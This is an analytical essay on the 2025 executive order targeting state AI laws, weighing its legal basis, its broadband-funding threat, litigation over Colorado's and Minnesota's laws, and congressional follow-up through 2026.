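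Winning in court might also hurt the administration, because a broad Commerce Clause ruling could invalidate Republican states' laws against "Big Tech censorship", as Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* pointed out. When the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit in April 2026, it argued that Colorado's law denied people equal protection. Its complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The department's lawyers may have shared the critics' doubts about the Commerce Clause argument, at least as applied to Colorado.

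### Changing the terms of federal money

The Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to decide how to spend federal money. An agency can therefore attach a condition to a grant only if Congress has authorised it. The condition must also relate to the programme's purpose and be clear enough for a state to know what it is agreeing to, as the Harvard Law Review essay explained.

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said in a statement quoted by PYMNTS that a president may not "unilaterally and retroactively change the conditions on federal grants". His objection fits BEAD well. Congress set a formula for dividing the money among the states and territories when it created the program in 2021, and the Commerce Department announced each one's share in June 2023, before anyone had suggested that the money depended on AI policy. The objection is weaker for a new discretionary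 grant, where the state would see the AI condition before accepting the money.

The White House said in the order that fragmented AI laws threaten broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, since a law requiring an AI company to publish its safety plans would hardly affect anyone's ability to lay cable.

He also described a close precedent. The Transportation Department had told states they must help enforce federal immigration law to receive its grants. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the condition exceeded the department's statutory powers, was arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

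States might find it harder to win a case about BEAD. Congress exempted the programme's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for calling an agency's action arbitrary. Congress also told courts hearing lawsuits under the BEAD statute to uphold the government's decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could try to avoid that rule by arguing that the agency had acted outside the statute altogether, but courts rarely accept this. Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* reported a more confident argument that states would be on solid ground because the BEAD law is about deploying service. Bullock thought no one knew for sure who would win, and his caution is justified because a court may have little power to correct even a badly reasoned decision.

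The best defence of the funding provisions is that they tell agencies to go only as far as the law allows. Congress has given some agencies so much discretion that they may be able to withhold a grant for almost any reason, so the Brennan Center's objection that the administration cannot alter terms set by Congress does not settle those cases. But Chilson did not make this defence of the broadband condition, which he considered legally risky.

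The Center for American Progress pointed out that the Commerce Department could pressure states less formally. In December 2025, 24 states and territories were still waiting for the department to approve their final BEAD plans. The secretary who oversaw those approvals would also decide which state AI laws were onerous. The department could delay a plan without citing an AI law, and the state would struggle to prove the reason.

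### Can an order be toothless and still chill?

Travis Hall, CDT's director for state engagement, told Route Fifty (*States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump’s efforts to stop them*, 2025) that the order was undoubtedly meant "to chill any actual oversight, accountability or regulation". CDT had called the order largely toothless. The Brennan Center also accused Trump of trying to intimidate states, and dismissed the order as "little more than political theater".

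The order could be legally "toothless" and still discourage states from passing AI laws, because a legal dispute brings costs and delay even if the state would win. But the threat works only if legislators take it seriously. Critics therefore had a reason to stress the order's weakness if they wanted states to keep legislating, and its danger if they wanted states to join a lawsuit.

Lawmakers sounded defiant at first. Brianna Titone, a Democratic sponsor of Colorado's law, called the order "a bunch of hot air". Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative in South Carolina, still planned to introduce a bill on chatbots in January. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reported that other sponsors of state bills scoffed at the order, and some vowed to sue. These reactions are weak evidence that the order would have no chilling effect, because sponsors of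 AI bills have every reason to sound defiant. Deterrence would show up mostly in bills that other legislators quietly softened or never introduced.

Chilson had written that the order was meant to have a chilling effect, so the disagreement is about which laws it would deter. Colorado's original law is a fair example of the vague, unworkable rules he complained of in *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*. Even Bullock, who thought the legal case against Colorado's law was poor, called it "a pretty bad law". But the Brennan Center counted at least 149 important state laws on AI and its risks since 2019, in at least 40 states, both Republican and Democratic. They cover uses such as AI in healthcare and hiring, and many have little in common with Colorado's.

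The order does not define "onerous", so it gives little assurance that the threat would fall mainly on bad laws. Jipping and Malcolm warned that different definitions could have "dramatically different results" for the states. A legislator who cannot tell which bills will provoke a lawsuit may avoid the whole subject, much as a company may avoid a product if it cannot tell what a vague state law forbids, an uncertainty Chilson objected to.

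The administration's later choices also suggest that its targets were broader than his. The Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law that few people would call one of the worst state AI laws. The law, which the legislature passed almost unanimously, bans AI tools that generate fake nude images of people. Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* that a federal judge refused to block it in September 2026.

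### Who should govern until Congress acts?

Some critics wanted a national standard but objected to the order's timing. In *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called preemption "a worthwhile goal". He acknowledged that the patchwork of state privacy laws is expensive for companies, especially small ones. But he argued that the order "puts the cart before the horse" by attacking state laws before there was anything to replace them. Congress had been working on a general privacy law for more than 20 years without passing one, so states had reason to doubt that a federal AI law would soon follow.

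Mehta also thought the urgency was unwarranted. He saw little evidence that state laws had slowed AI development so far, and expected fragmentation to become a bigger problem later. Chilson's case for a stopgap rests on the assumption that waiting for Congress would be harmful, which Mehta's view directly challenges. The more than 1,000 state bills proposed in 2025 are a reason for Congress to hurry, but they are weaker evidence that existing laws are doing damage, because by Mehta's count states had enacted only a little over 100.

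The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* went further than Mehta. "Vacuum" overstates what the order did, because state laws stayed in force and, as Ropes & Gray advised, companies had to keep complying with those laws unless a court struck them down. The center's phrase "legal limbo" is more accurate. The ten-year moratorium would have come much closer to creating a vacuum.

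EPIC instead proposed that Congress set minimum protections and let states add to them. This would address the concern about a gap in protections, but it would not satisfy the Abundance Institute or R Street, because companies would still face different state rules above the federal minimum.

Republican critics were also concerned about the independence of the states. Guffey agreed that governments should not overregulate AI, but did not believe that Washington could take away "my right to protect my constituents". He had written a letter to Congress, signed by 280 state lawmakers, opposing limits on state AI laws. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who had just proposed an AI bill of rights, told a roundtable that his state was acting within its rights under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Jipping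 and Malcolm, who were more sympathetic to Trump's aim, called a national framework "possible, even laudable", but feared that a broad campaign against state laws would stop states from exercising powers that the Constitution leaves to them, such as protecting children from sexual material online.

Some constitutional scholars turned this concern into a legal argument. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which courts derive from the Tenth Amendment, the federal government may not order state legislatures to pass laws or forbid them to do so. The argument is weak against this order, which gives instructions only to federal officials. It would be stronger if the federal government threatened to withhold so much money that a state had no real choice but to comply.

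The order's supporters replied that the states were already governing one another. R Street warned of a "Sacramento effect", in which companies follow California's rules everywhere because they cannot afford to leave its market. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas and a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, argued the point on democratic grounds in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* (2025). He wrote that congressional inaction was "tantamount to delegating AI governance to Sacramento" and subjected 300 million Americans to laws "enacted without their consent". He added that AI use was already highest in the states most eager to regulate it, so their rules might deprive people elsewhere of benefits that their own residents already enjoyed.

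The allies' best answer to the federalism objection is that a voter in Utah has no say in who runs California but may get an AI model shaped by California's rules. Pig farmers in Iowa had the same complaint about California's rules, however, and the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide whether the country needed a single rule.

Frazier also addressed his argument to Congress. He left open whether the task force would succeed, and insisted that representatives of the entire nation should make laws with national consequences. Trump also has a national electorate, which weakens the Harvard essay's charge that the executive branch lacks democratic legitimacy. But presidents do not make statutes, and Congress had declined to pass one limiting state AI laws. Frazier's principle supports the federal law he and Chilson wanted much more than it supports pressuring states before Congress has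 agreed to one.

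## Did the order do what the institute expected?

Federal agencies carried out only part of the order in its first year. The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before its deadline, but no other agency finished on time, according to a June commentary by Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Several of Chilson's predictions depended on steps that the other agencies had not taken by the dates in the table.

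| Provision | Deadline | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce Department's list of onerous laws | 11 March | Unpublished on 22 June; apparently still unpublished on 29 November |
| Broadband funding notice | 11 March | Unpublished on 29 September |
| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list on 22 June |
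| FTC policy statement | 11 March | Proposed on 1 July; not final on 29 November |
| Recommended legislation | None | White House framework published on 20 March |

### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's delay in publishing its list also affected the FCC and governors. The FCC was still waiting for the list in June, so there was no sign of the inquiry that Chilson had looked forward to. He had also expected governors to lobby about the list, but they did not have one. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the year's main federal moves against state AI laws. It named the order, the White House framework and the proposed FTC statement, but no list, which suggests that the department had still not published one.

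State legislators therefore had no federal list to compare their bills with in the first half of 2026, when most legislatures do their work. The lack of a list weakened the deterrent Chilson had hoped for.

The broadband condition also made little progress. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, was due to publish guidance on the non-deployment funds in March, alongside the notice tying them to state AI laws. Days before the deadline it said it was "taking additional time" to review comments on how states might use the money, and it released neither document, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that he expected a plan within two months. In June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised the guidance for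 the summer. On 4 September the agency said the guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). At the end of that month six senators, two of them Republicans, were still asking for it.

The delay kept up to $21 billion from all the states, regardless of their AI laws. Repealing those laws would not have gotten a state its money any sooner, so the threat gave legislators little reason to change them. States also had no condition to challenge in court, so Chilson's warning about legal risk remained untested. Meanwhile, NTIA decided to spend some of the $21 billion on another round of network building, which reduces the amount it could later make conditional on AI laws.

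The Center for American Progress had feared that the department would quietly hold up states' broadband plans instead. By early September NTIA had approved almost all of them and signed the agreements. The two exceptions Roll Call listed were Illinois, whose agreement still needed a signature, and California, which was waiting for another federal agency's approval. Both states have been active on AI safety, but so has New York, which was not on the list, so the two delays are too little evidence to show retaliation.

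Chilson had expected the conditions on other agencies' grants to have a relatively low impact. That was still correct in June, when the Associated Press found no indication that the administration had withheld money from any state over its AI laws. ABC News carried the report as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### A federal rule in place of state ones?

The FTC said in April that its policy statement would come out "very soon", and proposed a draft on 1 July by a 2–0 vote. Chilson had guessed that companies would cite the statement when defending themselves against state laws. They can cite the draft, but it will carry little weight with a judge until the agency adopts it, and it may not carry much after that.

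One development in the proposal favours the government. Critics had argued that a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing how it had adjusted its model. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) pointed out that the FTC might reply that federal law can displace a state law that obstructs its purpose, even if a company can obey both. The agency could argue that Colorado's law pushes developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court has tested this argument, and a judge would also have to accept the FTC's broad definition of deception.

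Under the proposal, a company might break federal law by steering its model towards an aim that users did not ask for and would not expect. A disclosure "buried in terms of service" might not protect it. Arnold & Porter says the risk would extend to businesses that adapt or deploy a model someone else built. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* called this approach "a fairly aggressive theory of regulating AI models".

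Some of the order's natural allies disliked it. *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reported that even supporters of preemption worried about free speech or doubted that the proposal would work. Three scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the FTC in August that "trading many regulators for one" would not help if the result still burdened innovation and expression (Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño, *Public Comment re*, 2026). This objection is serious for the Abundance Institute too, because Chilson and Smith had asked in 2025 for a single *light-touch* regime.

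### Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado is the best evidence that the task force could have the effect Chilson wanted. Musk's xAI sued on 9 April to block the state's 2024 law. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later the court barred the state from enforcing the law. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May that is based on giving people notice and takes effect on 1 January 2027. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

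Jung counted this as the task force's first legal victory, but the state had agreed to the pause, and it replaced the law before any court ruled on its validity. The case therefore supports Chilson's claim about deterrence more than the department's legal arguments, because a state facing an expensive lawsuit gave up the law he had criticised most.

It is less clear how much of that was due to the order. Polis had been unhappy with the law for some time and had supported the federal moratorium in 2025. The law was due to take effect within weeks, so legislators would have had to decide what to do about it anyway. xAI's lawsuit also didn't depend on the government joining it. The timing of the attorney general's agreement suggests that the department's involvement hastened the pause, but Colorado might well have rewritten the law without it.

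The rewrite didn't end the dispute with the federal government either. In July the FTC used the revised law as its main example of a state law that federal law may preempt, because developers might still be liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a model. Other states might reasonably conclude that softening a law will not satisfy the administration.

The department's other known intervention went worse. It supported xAI in the Minnesota case, but the judge refused to block that state's ban on fake nude images. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported the department's filing in August. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), it was a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view on a case. The choice of case was also hard to reconcile with the White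 House's earlier assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

The Associated Press wrote in June that the White House had given no sign that it would challenge a state's AI law in court. That overlooked Colorado, where the department had joined a company's lawsuit, though it had not filed its own. Jung thought the department would have a harder time in cases it brought alone, and noted that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

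In November the department announced a second AI task force, to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, described the task force as focused on misuse of the technology, so its creation does not show that the campaign against state laws had grown.

### Did states hold back?

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, told the Associated Press for its June report that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Some of the sponsors were Republicans. In Illinois, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, sponsored by the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, went to the governor with almost unanimous support. It built on the safety laws in California and New York, and would also require independent audits of whether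 developers follow their own policies.

These facts are evidence against a broad chilling effect, although a count of bills misses any that sponsors softened or dropped. Chilson had also hoped, more specifically, that states would avoid the *worst* laws.

The evidence on that point is a little better for him. According to ABC News, state lawmakers had stepped back from sweeping proposals, including efforts to hold developers responsible for biased systems, and were writing more targeted bills. But ABC attributed the change to governors who had vetoed or derailed earlier bills as too onerous for the industry. California's governor, for instance, vetoed a major AI safety bill in 2024, more than a year before the order. States were already learning to write narrower laws, and the order probably added some pressure to do so.

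Bullock had expected the funding threat to affect Republican-led states most, but Republican- and Democratic-led states alike restricted how chatbots may interact with people, especially children. This does not quite refute him, because Trump had told his advisers to leave child safety to the states, so a Republican legislator could write a chatbot bill without openly defying the president. The order may have influenced which subjects Republican-led states chose, even if it did not reduce the number of bills. The bipartisan vote in Illinois is harder to explain this way, because catastrophic risk was not on the list of carve-outs.

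### From the framework to a bill

Chilson mainly hoped that the order would lead to legislation. On 20 March 2026, the White House published the recommendations the order had called for, as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. In it, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state AI laws imposing undue burdens. Jung thought the framework had restarted a process that the Senate's 99–1 vote had halted, and that the administration had shifted its attention from agencies to Congress, "where it should be".

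The institute also pressed Congress. In January it backed a coalition letter calling for temporary preemption. In April, in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) compared the framework to a "term sheet", a document setting out what the parties to a business deal want. Critics had dismissed the four-page framework as empty. He replied that nearly every line took a position on a bill already before Congress, and he cited a letter from more than thirty organisations endorsing the framework.

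He also rejected the charge that preemption would give AI companies immunity, repeating his 2025 point that general laws would still apply. He said it targeted state laws that create new duties for developers, or new grounds for suing them, over harm that other people cause. This was very close to the limit on liability that he and Smith had proposed in March 2025. Lichfield's objection about new harms still applied, because a state could not fill a gap in general law by making the developer liable. Preemption would therefore protect developers, though "immunity" is too strong a word for that protection.

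Chilson's case had changed in one important way since the fight over the ten-year moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws without replacing them with federal ones. He now emphasised that six of the framework's seven sections dealt with matters other than restricting state laws, such as protecting children, preventing AI-enabled fraud and keeping data centres from raising people's electricity bills.

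That kind of exchange attracted the two senators whose amendment had removed the moratorium. In March, Blackburn released a draft bill that would preempt conflicting state laws. Cantwell joined Republican Todd Young on a bill about voluntary federal practices for AI, and both support a uniform national standard, according to Jung. This partly supports Chilson's view that the 99–1 vote did not show how senators felt about preemption in general.

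The most developed proposal came from the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. States could still enforce general-purpose laws and regulate how people deploy and use AI. In return, developers of the most advanced models would face reporting duties, mandatory outside audits and possible civil penalties, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026).

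The draft was far more modest than the ten-year moratorium, which also covered laws on the use of AI. It divided the subject much as Lichfield had suggested in 2025. The order may have helped produce the draft through the framework, but Roll Call (2026) called the draft "long-expected", so the sponsors might have written something similar anyway.

Even this version met strong opposition. A House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and the commission's co-chair Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, denounced all efforts to preempt the states. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The AI company Anthropic wanted any preemption "construed narrowly", with doubts resolved in the states' favour, so the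 industry was not united behind the kind of limit the institute wanted.

### After the elections

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced one part of the draft on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The act's preemption clause is even narrower. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect minors, regulate companies that deploy AI and set rules for their own purchases.

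The bill would give the federal government much stronger powers than anything Chilson and Smith had asked for. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* from Trahan's office (2026), the government could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million per violation per day. Wilful violations would be crimes. The institute had preferred a federal statute, but this one would increase regulation of the largest developers.

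The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of September. News From The States reported in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) that, by the end of that month, Congress looked unlikely to do anything substantial about AI before the November elections.

Democrats then won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard had become possible. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised plan for the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption", a federal minimum much like the one EPIC had proposed. The plan would let California and New York keep stricter rules, the result Chilson had warned against in April.

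Trump could veto such a bill. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argued after the elections that a Congress that wanted heavier regulation and a president who preferred a light touch might have to compromise (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). They might also fail to agree, which would leave the stopgap in place. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan will then be negotiating as a member of the majority.
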